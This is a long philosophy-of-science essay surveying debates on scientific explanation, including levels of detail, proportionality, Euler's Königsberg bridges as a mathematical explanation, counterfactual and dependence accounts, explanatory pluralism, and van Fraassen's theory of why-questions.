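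Pettit's argument makes such explanations respectable without showing that any of them is true. To know that self-interest is held in reserve when people keep promises, we would need evidence about what they would do in situations that may never have arisen. Tieffenbach (2016) finds this idea of virtual self-interest helpful for understanding invisible-hand explanations, in which people pursuing their own ends bring about a result that nobody intended. But she doubts that it reconciles economists' account of the mind with the ordinary one.

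Resilience also supports pluralism less than the flask does. Decency explains why people keep their promises, and self-interest explains a different fact, that they would go on keeping them if decency failed. The same does not seem true of the flask. Molecule A explains why it cracked, but the boiling seems to explain that too, and not only why the flask was bound to crack. The boiling ensured the presence of the impact that broke the glass, whereas the posts stayed in reserve. People also cite the boiling when asked simply why the flask cracked.

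### Smaller or only more particular?

Mäki (2003), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2*, objects that Jackson and Pettit, in their conductor example, confuse smaller grain with greater particularity, and the macro-level with "someone or other". "Bob coughed" is more particular than "someone coughed", but it doesn't describe anything smaller. A smaller-grained explanation would mention the muscles in Bob's chest or the air in his throat. "Someone coughed" isn't a macro-level explanation either, because that would cite some feature of the audience as a whole, such as its restlessness.

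Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, similarly distinguishes the coarse/fine difference from the macro/micro one. In her example, a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles an hour and would have crashed at any speed over 30. "It was doing 50" is finer than "it was doing over 30", but both describe the whole car. Moving from a macro explanation to a micro one usually involves replacing a single causal claim with a network of claims about the parts.

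With this distinction in hand, we can see that the flask example involves two changes rather than one. There are three things to cite:

- Molecule A hit the glass hard enough to break it.
- Some molecule or other hit the glass hard enough to break it.
- The water was boiling.

The second explanation is less particular than the first, but it is still about single molecules. Only the third is about a property of the water as a whole. The second already gives much of the comparative information, because it doesn't depend on which molecule was involved.

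Elster could accept everything about comparative information and still insist on explaining crime in terms of individuals, as long as he could say "some of the people who lost their jobs" instead of "Smith and Jones". He could even accept the unemployment rate, which is a count of individuals. But the structures that social theorists have argued over, such as class systems and the organisation of states, are much further from being counts of individuals, and we can't learn much about them from the conductor example.

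Mäki's objection seems right about the conductor, and about the uranium in the previous section, where "some atoms decayed" is no larger in scale than "B and D decayed". It is weaker against the flask example. "Some molecule hit the glass hard enough" could be true of lukewarm water too, by an extraordinary fluke. To learn that a hard enough impact was nearly inevitable, we need the temperature, which a single molecule doesn't have. So the argument Mäki objects to shows that greater detail can lose explanatory information, and the flask shows that this can happen when we go down to smaller parts. The argument is weaker as a defence of the large-scale explanations that Elster and his opponents disagreed about.

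### The pigeon that would peck at anything

If leaving out details can improve an explanation, we might also leave out too many. The standard example of such an improvement, which List and Menzies borrowed from Yablo, is a pigeon that pecks at red things. When she pecks at a scarlet target, it seems better to say that she pecked because it was red than because it was scarlet. Yablo calls the red colour more *proportional* to the effect, meaning roughly that it includes enough to account for the pecking and nothing more. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he also makes the stronger claim that "the red colour caused her to peck" is true and "the scarlet colour caused her to peck" is false.

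*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of this literature, distinguishes three ways to understand the preference for red over scarlet. The explanation by scarlet might be false, true but less explanatory, or merely an odd thing to say in most conversations. The wrong level of detail would make an explanation incorrect only on the first view, and another example in the survey makes that view hard to believe. Socrates died because he drank hemlock. Many other poisons would also have killed him, so if superfluous detail made causal claims false, it would be false that hemlock killed Socrates. "He drank some poison" doesn't seem to be a better explanation than "he drank hemlock" either.

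Suppose, as Franklin-Hall does, that the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles her or offers her food. Then we could explain her pecking at the scarlet target by saying that she saw something red, or someone tickled her, or someone offered her food. This leaves out even more detail than "she saw something red" and covers every circumstance in which she would have pecked, but it is a terrible explanation. Anyone who thinks "red" explains the pecking better than "scarlet" therefore has to say why we should not abstract further. Philosophers call this the Goldilocks problem, since the aim is an explanation that is neither too detailed nor too abstract.

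The tickling example is less of a problem for Jackson and Pettit than for most, because they never claimed that coarser explanations are better. They can say that the long disjunction gives a lot of comparative information and very little contrastive information. But they seem committed to counting it as a correct explanation, since if it is true, one of the things that make the pigeon peck must have been present. That leaves them without an account of why scientists would never offer it. Other philosophers have tried to supply one.

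Michael Strevens starts with a model of the physical process that led to an event, detailed enough to entail that the event occurs. He then removes as much detail as possible while the model still entails the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference to it. As Potochnik describes the account in *Explanation and Understanding*, a second requirement limits how much detail can be removed. The physical processes that the model covers must form a connected group, with no gaps in similarity between them. "Seeing a red card" meets this requirement because shades of red, such as scarlet and crimson, blend into one another. "Seeing a red card or being tickled" does not, because no gradual series of cases connects the two.

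But the same requirement also excludes explanations that scientists value. Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to explain why the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. The equations apply to foxes and rabbits as well as to sharks and fish, although foxes and sharks hunt in physically very different ways. Strevens allows such explanations only relative to a *framework*, a set of facts that we take as given, such as that one species eats the other. He considers them inferior to an explanation that needs no framework. Potochnik replies that if they were inferior, we would expect scientists to try to get rid of them, and biologists show no sign of wanting to get rid of "predator", "gene" or "camouflage". Strevens admits that frameworks are the only way he can see to exclude the disjunctions without excluding these as well. Potochnik proposes accepting explanations with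 frameworks as fully good ones. That seems closer to scientific practice, but what goes into the framework depends on the interests of the person asking, so we lose Strevens's single best explanation of each event.

**Interventionists favour a level of detail at which we can still see what to change.** Franklin-Hall points out that Woodward's basic theory seems to favour the most detailed explanation, because a description of every molecule answers more questions about what would have happened under interventions than a description of the whole. Woodward therefore also requires proportionality, which means that an explanation should accurately convey when the effect would have been different and should not distinguish between causes that lead to the same effect.

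Franklin-Hall argues that this addition does either too little or too much. "The pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet rather than some other colour" fails the requirement, since it wrongly implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. But "because it was scarlet rather than cyan" passes, since the pigeon would have ignored a cyan (greenish-blue) target. To prefer "red" to this explanation, interventionists have to object that it leaves out the other colours, and ask for an explanation that covers every possibility. But then they should prefer "red, or tickled, or offered food", which covers even more.

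Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends the interventionists by appealing to their view that the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have made the outcome different. If we know that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, we know that showing her a green one would have prevented it. If we know only that the target was red or someone tickled her or someone offered her food, we can't tell whether to change the target, stop the tickling or take away the food. Blanchard adds that the disjunction is a perfectly good answer to the general question "Why do pigeons peck?" This is persuasive because it explains why the same list seems absurd when we are explaining a single peck and sensible when we are explaining pecking in general.

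It doesn't handle the hemlock case as well, since we know how to save Socrates if we know he drank poison. Bradley's distinction between omitting details and using a functional term may help. "Poison" means something like "whatever harms living things", so "if he drinks poison, it will harm him" is nearly empty, whereas "if he drinks hemlock, it will harm him" is a discovery about a plant. The explanation that appealed to fragility in the previous section had the same defect.

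Interventionists face a further difficulty, which brings back the preference for fine grain. A table could list every shade of every colour and whether the pigeon would peck at it. Woodward's original requirement counted against such a table because it draws needless distinctions, such as the one between scarlet and crimson, when the pigeon pecks at both. He later dropped that part of the requirement, following an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If a quantity Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22, and X was in fact 3, it is hard to see why "because X was 3" should be a worse explanation than "because X was either 3 or 22". Under the revised requirement, the table explains the pecking as well as "red" does, so coarse grain is allowed but never required. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that explanations in terms of fundamental physics would therefore satisfy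 the revised requirement best, if anyone could give them.

This supports Elster less than it appears to. He preferred more detail about what actually happened, whereas the table contains all the comparative information as well as all the detail. Jackson and Pettit showed that adding such detail can mean losing comparative information, but they didn't show that it must, and in the table it doesn't.

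**Kinney and Lombrozo would stop adding detail where it would not change a decision.** In The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, the philosopher David Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo imagine that one brand of cigarettes causes slightly more lung cancer than the others. An explanation that mentions the brand conveys more about what cancer depends on. Yet people who want to avoid cancer may reasonably not care about the brand, because they should not smoke any of them. Kinney makes this precise by asking how much someone would pay to learn the state of a cause before acting.

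Suppose the risk of cancer is 1 per cent for non-smokers, 15 per cent for smokers of most brands and 16 per cent for smokers of the worst one. A clinic that scans everybody whose risk is above 5 per cent would pay to learn whether a patient smokes, but not which brand, because it would scan smokers of any brand. An insurer that adjusts its premiums for every percentage point of risk would also pay to learn the brand. The best level of detail for the clinic is therefore "smoker or non-smoker", while the insurer needs something finer. Kinney (2019), in *The problem of granularity for scientific explanation*, concludes that there is rarely a unique level of detail at which to explain something, and that one explanation is deeper than another only relative to a particular agent facing a particular decision.

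In a reply on The Brains Blog, Woodward grants much of this for cases where a coarser description loses information, but he points out that in other cases practically none is lost. The temperature of a dilute gas and a few other such quantities contain virtually everything about the positions and momenta of its molecules that is relevant to explaining its pressure. This is a fact of physics and doesn't depend on anyone's decisions. Where information is lost, we have to weigh the loss against simplicity or against how widely an explanation applies, and Woodward doubts that there is a single objectively correct standard for doing this.

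### Several explanations under one definition

Woodward's doubt, like most of the dispute over how detailed an explanation should be, is about what makes one explanation better than another. The clinic and the insurer agree that smoking causes cancer and that the worst brand causes slightly more of it. Each could accept the other's explanation as correct and still have no use for it. Yablo is the exception, since he thinks the explanation that mentions scarlet cites something that was not a cause.

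Jackson and Pettit reject only the second step of the argument for small grain. They keep the first, Lewis's definition, and use it to defend both explanations of the cracked flask. It is correct to cite either the boiling or the impact of molecule A, because both give true information about how the flask came to crack. By the same standard, it would be incorrect to say that the flask cracked because its label was blue. Their argument therefore supports pluralism about explanations while applying a single standard of correctness.

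Yablo and Jackson and Pettit apply conflicting rules to "scarlet", but this doesn't establish pluralism about standards, because Yablo may simply be wrong, as the case of Socrates suggests. Jackson and Pettit's definition may also be too narrow to serve as a single standard for all of science, because it applies only to things that have causes. It fits the flask and the burglaries well, but it is less clear how it would apply to an explanation of why 23 jars won't go into three equal rows.

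## Can one definition cover explanation in every science?

Lewis's definition, on which explaining an event means giving information about its causes, fits crashes and cracked flasks well. A monist needs a definition that also fits all the other, very varied things scientists count as explaining. In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any animal behaviour. If someone asks why a male chaffinch sings in spring, an answer about mechanism is that longer days raise the bird's testosterone, which acts on the parts of its brain that control its voice. An answer about development is that it heard adult males when it was young and learned to copy them. An answer about function is that singing attracts females and keeps rivals away. An answer about evolution is that chaffinches inherited the ability to learn songs from the common ancestor of the songbirds.

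These answers don't compete. A biologist who has traced the hormones has no reason to deny that the bird learned its song, so birdsong is another good case for pluralism about explanations, though a weaker one for pluralism about kinds of explanation. Hormones and learning are causes within the bird's life, and its ancestry supplies earlier causes. The answer about function seems to cite an effect of singing, but if it means that ancestors who sang left more offspring, it also cites past causes. If it means only that singing helps chaffinches to breed now, it explains something different, which is why the habit would be hard to lose, much as Pettit thought that self-interest explains the resilience of promise-keeping.

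Some explanations leave out the history of what they explain. In many species about half the offspring are male, and the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher explained this by asking what would happen if they were not. Suppose a generation has 100 males and 200 females, who together have 600 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average six young each and the females three. Parents who produce mostly sons will then have more grandchildren than parents who produce mostly daughters, and any inherited tendency to produce sons will spread. As it spreads, males become less scarce and the advantage shrinks, until it disappears when the numbers are equal. If males outnumber females, the reverse happens. Economists explain prices in a similar way. The price of wheat tends toward the level at which buyers want as much as farmers offer, because unsold wheat drives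 a higher price down and shortages drive a lower price up.

An *equilibrium explanation* of this sort shows that a system would have ended up in the same state from almost any starting point. Fisher's explanation fits countless histories, but it still gives information about causes, because it describes a pressure that acts on any population with unequal numbers of males and females. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the pressure ensures that some series of births and matings will restore the balance, without determining which. Some philosophers deny that equilibrium explanations are causal, since they leave out where the system started and what route it took, but this seems too hasty. Particular causal theories may still have trouble accounting for equilibrium explanations. Shaheen mentions that it is difficult to extend Strevens's theory, which strips a causal model down to the details that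 made a difference, to equilibrium explanations in economics.

### The bridges of Königsberg

The hardest cases for a causal definition are those in which the explanation seems to be mathematical. In the eighteenth century, the Prussian city of Königsberg had seven bridges, and nobody managed to take a walk that crossed each of them exactly once. In 1735, the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed why no such walk was possible.

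The seven bridges joined four areas of land: an island in the river, the north bank, the south bank, and the land to the east between two branches of the river. Five bridges touched the island and three touched each of the other areas. Every time the walker arrives by one bridge in an area where the walk neither starts nor finishes, they must leave by another. The walk therefore uses that area's bridges in pairs, and it can cross each of them exactly once only if their number is even. Only the areas where the walk starts and finishes can have an odd number. So a walk that crosses every bridge once is possible only if at most two areas have an odd number of bridges, and Königsberg had four.

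Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, contrasts Euler's explanation with one that cites an ordinary cause, such as a gunman waiting to shoot anyone who tried the walk. He calls Euler's explanation *distinctively mathematical* because it shows that the outcome was inevitable to a greater degree than any cause could make it. On the usual view, the laws of nature could have been different, but no change in them would have let anybody complete the walk. An explanation can use mathematics without being distinctively mathematical. Physicists need an integral to explain the strength of the electric field around a charged wire, but the integral only adds up the contributions of the wire's parts, and those contributions are causal.

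Lange admits that such explanations often mention causes. In his simplest example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, much as the shop assistant failed with 23 jars. With 24 strawberries she could have succeeded, so according to both Lewis's theory and Woodward's, the number of strawberries is a cause of her failure. But Lange thinks the explanation doesn't work by describing causes. The arithmetic would rule out an equal division even in a world with no causal processes. A moving shadow, which Salmon doesn't count as a causal process, couldn't cross each of the seven bridges exactly once any more than a person could.

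A follower of Lewis might reply that Euler gave negative causal information, namely that no series of causes leads to a successful walk. Lewis said the same kind of thing about the star that stops collapsing. Lange agrees that we learn this from Euler, but points out that any fact tells us something about what causes what. If the cat is on the mat, for example, then no event is caused by the cat being somewhere else. If that were enough, Lewis's definition would exclude almost nothing. Lewis can exclude the licence plate from the explanation of the crash only if explanations work by giving causal information, and in Euler's case that information looks like a by-product.

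Causes kept the bridges in place while people walked. Lange replies that the question presupposes that the bridges stayed in place. If one had fallen into the river halfway through an attempt, the attempt would not have counted.

Lange is stricter than some philosophers about which explanations count as distinctively mathematical. Certain cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. A cicada with a 12-year cycle could meet a predator with a four-year cycle every time it emerged, whereas a cicada with a 13-year cycle would meet it only once in 52 years. Alan Baker regards this as a mathematical explanation of why the cycles are prime. Lange considers it causal because it appeals to what natural selection favoured. In his view, only the narrower fact that prime cycles coincide less often with those of predators has a distinctively mathematical explanation.

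Several philosophers think that Lange's own examples are causal too. Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue that supposedly mathematical explanations of physical facts are essentially causal. Strevens treats Euler's explanation as a very abstract causal one, in which the layout of the bridges made the difference and the mathematics helps us see this. Desmond (2019), in *Shades of Grey*, suggests that such disagreements arise partly because philosophers have different alternatives in mind. Strevens selects the explanation from all the causes at work, whereas Philippe Huneman, who calls Euler's explanation non-causal, selects a mathematical property of the layout on which the outcome would depend even if the laws of nature were radically different.

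This begins to look like a dispute about how widely to use the word "causal". A monist cares more about whether one definition, whatever it is called, covers both Euler's explanation and the explanation of the crash.

### What would have been different

We can also use Euler's reasoning to work out what would have made the walk possible. Each bridge touches two areas, so removing any one of the seven leaves two areas with an even number of bridges instead of an odd number. Without the bridge between the island and the land to the east, for example, the four areas have 4, 3, 3 and 2 bridges. A walker could then start on the north bank, cross to the island and back by the two bridges there, go east, continue to the south bank, and finish by crossing to the island and back. This route uses each of the six remaining bridges once.

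Alexander Reutlinger and several others have therefore proposed that all explanations, causal or not, work by supporting *counterfactuals*, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward already required this of causal explanations. Reutlinger's theory drops the requirement that the difference come about through an intervention, so that mathematical explanations can qualify too. Khalifa, Doble and Millson, in *Counterfactuals and Explanatory Pluralism*, take his 2016 version as the most precise. On that version, some generalisations and particular conditions explain an outcome if and only if

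1. the generalisations, the conditions and the description of the outcome are all at least approximately true,
2. the generalisations and conditions together entail the outcome, or entail a probability for it, and
3. the generalisations support at least one counterfactual on which different conditions would have changed the outcome or its probability.

Euler's explanation meets the definition. His theorem is the generalisation, and the city's layout is the condition. Together they entail that nobody completed the walk, and somebody might have completed it if the city had had one bridge fewer.

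However, this treats the layout as something that could have been different, whereas Lange treats it as part of the question. If we ask why nobody can cross each bridge exactly once in *that arrangement*, removing a bridge changes the question. We can then vary only the theorem, and it is very unclear what would have happened if the theorem had been false. The counterfactual theory can easily explain why people failed in Königsberg, but it has more trouble explaining why they would fail anywhere with the same layout.

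The three conditions also admit cases that explain nothing. Khalifa and colleagues use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip grows exponentially, in the simplified form

number of transistors = 2^((year − 1975) / 1.5).

For 1990, the formula gives 2^10, or 1,024. The formula and the date together entail this number, and they also imply that it would have been smaller if the date had been earlier. But advances in engineering, not the date, explain why the chips had so many transistors.

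Woodward's theory excludes this case, because nobody can intervene on the date in a way that affects chips only through the date. Khalifa and colleagues consider a compromise on the monist's behalf, which keeps Woodward's ban on changes that reach the outcome by some other route but allows the dependence between explanans and explanandum to be non-causal. This still excludes the Moore's law case, but it also excludes explanations of a whole by its parts. Suppose that a committee is good at solving problems because its members are clever and listen to one another. Removing the cleverest member changes the membership, but the same act also directly changes the committee's abilities, which breaks the rule. If the monist relaxes the rule, the theory accepts bad explanations again. For example, it would let ice cream sales explain murders, when in fact hot weather increases both.

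A monist could make an exception for parts and wholes, much as interventionists already refuse to ask what would happen if a glass lost its fragility but kept its molecular structure. This exception seems reasonable by itself, but it means that one rule applies to causes and another to parts. Each further exception would make the definition look more like a list of separate rules.

The theory also seems to exclude some explanations wrongly. In *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity*, Rice and Rohwer (2021) imagine that Julie throws a rock through a classroom window and that Michael's rock arrives just after it. Julie's throw explains why the window broke, although it would have broken without her. A monist can correctly reply that without her throw the window would have broken a moment later and in a slightly different way. But a teacher who wants to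 know who broke the window can be satisfied with the answer "Julie" without knowing this. List and Menzies had the same problem with uranium atoms B and D, since the decay of either would have been enough.

Khalifa and colleagues object more generally that an explanation can support counterfactuals without working by means of them. Human beings designed every car, but this isn't what enables a car to carry people. Their main example is that at every moment, some pair of points on exactly opposite sides of the equator has the same temperature. Suppose it is 30 degrees at one point and 24 degrees at the point opposite. The first point is 6 degrees warmer than its opposite, and the second is 6 degrees cooler. If we move along the equator from the first point to the second, comparing each place with the one opposite, the difference goes from +6 to −6. Temperature doesn't jump, so somewhere on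 the way the difference must be zero.

According to Khalifa and colleagues, this explanation works by showing that some point on the equator must, as a matter of mathematics, have the same temperature as the point opposite it, and we don't need to know what would have changed that result. They argue that it is hard to evaluate what would have happened if temperature could jump between neighboring points, because such jumps go against basic physics. This example is less convincing than the Moore's law example. If temperature could jump, half of the equator could be at 30 degrees and the other half at 20, and then no point would match its opposite. Someone who sees this seems to understand better why the result holds.

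Another of their examples is about why something would *not* have been different. Near a critical point, many fluids and magnets behave in the same way although they have little in common at the molecular level. Physicists explain this by renormalisation, a procedure that repeatedly averages over small-scale detail and so shows that the detail is irrelevant. Khalifa and colleagues argue that for at least one question about these systems, no other information is needed to answer it. A monist could widen the third condition to include counterfactuals in which the outcome stays the same, but they would still regard that as pluralism. That seems harsh, because finding out what an outcome depends on naturally includes finding out what it doesn't depend on. Fisher's argument, for example, shows that the sex ratio depends on the resources needed to raise young but not on the starting numbers. If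 a son took twice the resources of a daughter to raise, the ratio would settle at one son for every two daughters.

### Dependence in the wrong direction

Hempel's theory let a flagpole's shadow explain the pole's height. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, show that the same problem can arise with bridges. Suppose that Marta walks through Königsberg in 1756 and crosses each bridge exactly once. Euler's theorem then implies that either zero or two of the land areas have an odd number of bridges. This argument has the same form as Euler's explanation, with one premise about the city and one about mathematics. But Marta's walk is only evidence about the layout. If anything explains the layout, it is the decisions of the people who ran the city.

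The example is a problem for Lange because the backward argument is just as mathematically necessary as the forward one. According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Lange replied that a genuine explanation relies on facts that help to constitute the task or arrangement, and that the backward arguments don't rely on such facts. The layout of the bridges is part of what it is to attempt that walk. Craver and Povich had anticipated this reply. We can ask why a city *whose bridges Marta crossed once each* has no more than two areas with an odd number of bridges, which makes her walk as much a part of the question as the layout was before. Lange would need a principle for deciding what belongs to a task, and it is not obvious what that would be.

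Reutlinger's theory has the same problem. If one bridge had been missing, the walk would have been possible, but it is also true that if the walk had been possible, the layout would have been different. Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues that the theory needs a further ingredient because counterfactual dependence can run both ways when explanation runs only one way. He questions whether an ingredient that works for causal explanations could also work for non-causal ones. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, agrees that the problem is serious and looks for a solution in the wider theory within which the explanation is given.

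Woodward's test gives the right answer for Königsberg. The city can make the walk possible by demolishing a bridge, but a friend who persuades Marta to stay at home doesn't change the bridges. This supports Craver and Povich's conclusion that ordinary facts about the world, such as what produces what, determine which fact explains which, even when the necessity is mathematical. The test doesn't help when nobody could change either fact. For example, physicists explain the conservation of energy by the principle that the laws of nature are the same at all times. Lange considers this a non-causal explanation, and no intervention could show that the principle explains the conservation rather than the reverse.

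Philosophers still have not settled the matter. In *Non-causal Explanations of Social and Biological Networks*, Kostić and Pincock (2026) examine an explanation from network theory that applies both to groups of people and to brains. They find two workable ways to interpret it, one that relies on objective facts about the networks and one that is pragmatic.

Craver and Povich also show how easily one kind of explanation can be turned into another. Suppose we ask why a ten-metre flagpole casts a 17.3-metre shadow, *given* that the sun is at 30 degrees and that light travels in straight lines. The question now includes the physics, so the answer needs only trigonometry, and the explanation counts as distinctively mathematical. Many causal explanations could be converted in the same way. If the difference between causal and mathematical explanation sometimes lies only in how the question is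 worded, it is a poor basis for pluralism about kinds of explanation.

### Objective dependence and shared words

Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, builds direction into his definition of explanation. A model explains a phenomenon if and only if it gives approximately true information about what the phenomenon depends on in the world. According to Povich, philosophers concluded from the flagpole that explanations are about causes, when they should have concluded that explanations are about objective dependence, of which causation is one variety. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because the storm depends on the air pressure, not the barometer. The committee's abilities depend on its members, the number of transistors doesn't depend on the date, and the layout of Königsberg doesn't depend on Marta.

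These verdicts are right, but it is less clear that the definition produces them. If our only reason for saying that the layout doesn't depend on Marta is that her walk obviously doesn't explain it, then "depends" is just another word for "is explained by". Woodward's test lets us check what depends on what in causal cases without assuming anything about explanation, but we have no comparable test for mathematics. In *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, Povich acknowledges that the account is incomplete until somebody shows how a physical fact could depend on a mathematical one. *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* is about the same difficulty. Pure mathematics doesn't describe anything physical, so it is puzzling that we can use it to find out what physical facts depend on.

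Shaheen defends a much less demanding monism. On this view, all explanations, inside science and outside it, are alike in that people use the same explanatory words to express the same general concepts. Everyday concepts are usually vague, and a vague concept can be made precise in more than one way, so having several precise theories of explanation is not evidence of several concepts. Shaheen uses this point against a group of pluralists at Ghent, who complained that Hempel had never surveyed scientists about whether they were really looking for deductions from laws. Hempel had said explicitly that he wasn't describing how scientists talk. He was offering a precise replacement for a vague notion, which could be a good one even if it departed from ordinary usage in places.

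Other pluralists object that such a general concept must be empty, and some argue that even the word "because" doesn't fix a direction of explanation. Shaheen replies that if the shadow is long because the pole is tall, the pole can't also be tall because the shadow is long. This seems right, so we can't accept both derivations as explanations, but it doesn't tell us which one to reject. Hempel and Salmon could mean the same thing by "because" and still disagree about shadows, just as two judges can mean the same thing by "fair" and disagree about whether a prison sentence is fair. So a shared concept doesn't settle a dispute over standards. Shaheen also admits that the label "monist" would be slightly misleading outside this debate, because we have two sets of explanatory concepts, one causal and the other only metaphorically causal.

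### Pincock's dilemma

Even Salmon, one of the main champions of causal explanation, became a pluralist who favoured a "peaceful coexistence" of causal and unifying accounts, as Reutlinger and Saatsi (2017) describe in *Introduction to Explanation Beyond Causation*. His favourite example was a child's helium balloon on an aeroplane, which drifts towards the front of the cabin as the plane speeds up for take-off. One explanation is that the rear wall of the cabin pushes on the air and raises the pressure behind the balloon. Another uses Einstein's principle that acceleration has the same effects as gravity. The plane's acceleration acts like gravity pulling towards the back of the cabin, and a helium balloon moves in the opposite direction to gravity. Both explanations seem correct, and the second brings the balloon under a principle that also covers many other phenomena.

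In *Non-causal Explanations in the Humanities*, den Boef and van Woudenberg (2025) discuss explanations in history, linguistics, literary theory and archaeology that don't seem to fit the causal theory. *Explanatory pluralism in political science* (2025) similarly argues against the assumption that political scientists explain only by citing causes. Such examples count against the view that all explanations are causal. They are less of a problem for Reutlinger or Povich, who were already looking for a broader account.

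Margaret Morrison argues that no philosophical theory could capture all the forms that scientific explanations take, including causal and structural ones. Christopher Pincock has raised a dilemma for pluralists like her. If explanations have nothing in common, it is a mystery why they all count as explanations. If they share a feature, it seems to unite them into a single type, which would make pluralism false.

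The second half of the dilemma is weaker. Copper and gold are both metals, but they are different metals. Similarly, in Pincock's own solution, as Rice and Rohwer describe it, every explanation cites some kind of dependence, and the contrast in the why-question determines which kind it must be. Rice and Rohwer find this too thin, because it doesn't say which sorts of dependence explain, or why. It also leaves unclear whether pluralism about kinds is true. Pluralism is false if "dependence" stands for one relation that comes in several varieties. If the word is only a label for several unrelated relations, pluralism is true, but then Pincock has not said what those relations share.

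Rice and Rohwer try to avoid both halves. They go through the features that philosophers have proposed as necessary for explanation and find an exception to each. Julie's rock shows that we can explain an outcome by something it doesn't counterfactually depend on. The strawberries show that we need not cite causes, and the bridges show that the explaining facts need not come before what they explain. Many explanations in biology cite no laws. An explanation need not make the outcome expected, since we can explain a run of 100 heads by the workings of a fair coin and still find it astonishing. Nor does an explanation need to be wholly true. When physicists explain why fluids change abruptly from one phase to another, their mathematics requires an infinite number of particles, but every real fluid has a finite number. Reutlinger answers that idealisations like this distort only what makes no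 difference. Rice and Rohwer reply that this one distorts things that do make a difference, and that the explanation fails without it.

They conclude that explanation is a *cluster concept*, like Wittgenstein's example of a game. No feature is common to all games, but the features of different games overlap enough to hold the concept together. Similarly, each of several overlapping sets of features is enough to make something an explanation, but no feature belongs to every set. This would account well for the history of the subject, in which philosophers have proposed necessary features and others have found counterexamples.

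It is difficult to say which sets of features are enough for an explanation. Rice and Rohwer claim that the backward derivation of the flagpole's height doesn't match any of their sets, but it seems to match their set for mathematical explanation, which requires a mathematical fact, true premises, and information about counterfactual dependence. The derivation uses trigonometry, its premises are true, and it gives the height the pole would have had if the shadow had been longer. They could add that the dependence has to run in the right direction. But backward explanations are no better in ecology or statistics than in geometry, so they would have to add this requirement to every set, and explanations would then share an informative necessary feature after all.

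Rice and Rohwer therefore escape only part of the dilemma. They show that a concept can hold together without a feature common to all its instances, which answers the worry that explanations without such a feature would have nothing to do with one another. But they don't explain what makes their sets of features explanatory. When a set includes a bad case, they propose refining the set, which assumes we can already tell that the case is bad.

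We can usually tell whether something is an explanation without a definition of explanation, just as people can agree that a sentence is ungrammatical before anyone has stated the rule it breaks. Lange, Craver, Povich, and Rice and Rohwer disagree about almost every definition, but they all test definitions against much the same judgments about particular cases. For example, none of them thinks that the length of a flagpole's shadow explains the flagpole's height. If they are right about such cases, the failure to find one definition is a reason to doubt explanatory monism, but not to think that the shadow explains the height by some other, equally good standard.

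## Does the correctness of an explanation depend on who asks?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argues that the length of a shadow sometimes does explain the height of the thing that casts it. The argument is part of his empiricist view of science, which holds that scientists aim for theories that fit everything we can observe, and can accept a theory without believing in the atoms or other unobservable things it describes. Explanation looks like a problem for this view because, if it were a special relation between a theory and the facts, beyond accurate description, scientists would seem to want more than a good fit with observation. Van Fraassen answers that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, and that the context supplies what an explanation adds to a description. An explanation answers a why-question, and people in different contexts use the same words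 to ask different questions.

### The parts of a why-question

On this theory, a why-question has three parts. The *topic* is the fact the questioner wants explained. The *contrast class* contains the topic and its alternatives. The *relevance relation* is the connection something must have to the topic and the contrast class to be the sort of reason the questioner wants. The words of the question usually express only the topic, and the context supplies the rest.

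"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be three different questions. Someone may want to know why Adam ate it rather than Eve or the serpent, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the last question but a bad answer to the second, because a pear would have dealt with his hunger just as well.

Some contrasts leave a question with no answer. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, a doctor can reply that the son had untreated syphilis. But suppose everyone at the son's country club also had untreated syphilis, and somebody asks why he got paresis and the other members didn't. Medicine can't explain that difference, and van Fraassen thinks the doctor should reject the question.

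The relevance relation can change while the topic stays the same. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The answer is impudent if the father wanted to hear that they were expecting company. But if the two are rewiring the house and the father is afraid he has caused a short circuit that bypasses the switch, the same answer tells him what he needs to know.

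Van Fraassen writes a question as ⟨P, X, R⟩, for the topic, the contrast class and the relevance relation. "Because A" is a direct answer to it if

1. P is true,
2. everything else in X is false,
3. A is true, and
4. A bears the relation R to P and X.

The word "because" indicates only that the fourth condition holds. An empiricist can therefore use it without committing to any claim about necessity or about what would have happened otherwise.

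A direct answer can still be a poor one. We can judge it by how probable it is given what we already accept, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer is better. An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Ten have a probability of 9.9 per cent each, and the other 990 share the remaining 1 per cent. One of the ten occurs. Given the answer, that outcome has a probability of 9 per cent and each of the other 999 has about 0.09 per cent. The outcome is now slightly less probable than before, but about a hundred times as probable as any alternative.

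Comparing answers can also show that one of them is irrelevant. At one university, women had a lower admission rate than men because they more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants, although each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. If Janet applied in history and was rejected, "because she applied in history" explains her rejection better than "because she is a woman". Once we know the department, her sex makes no difference to her chances. That is a fact about the university, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

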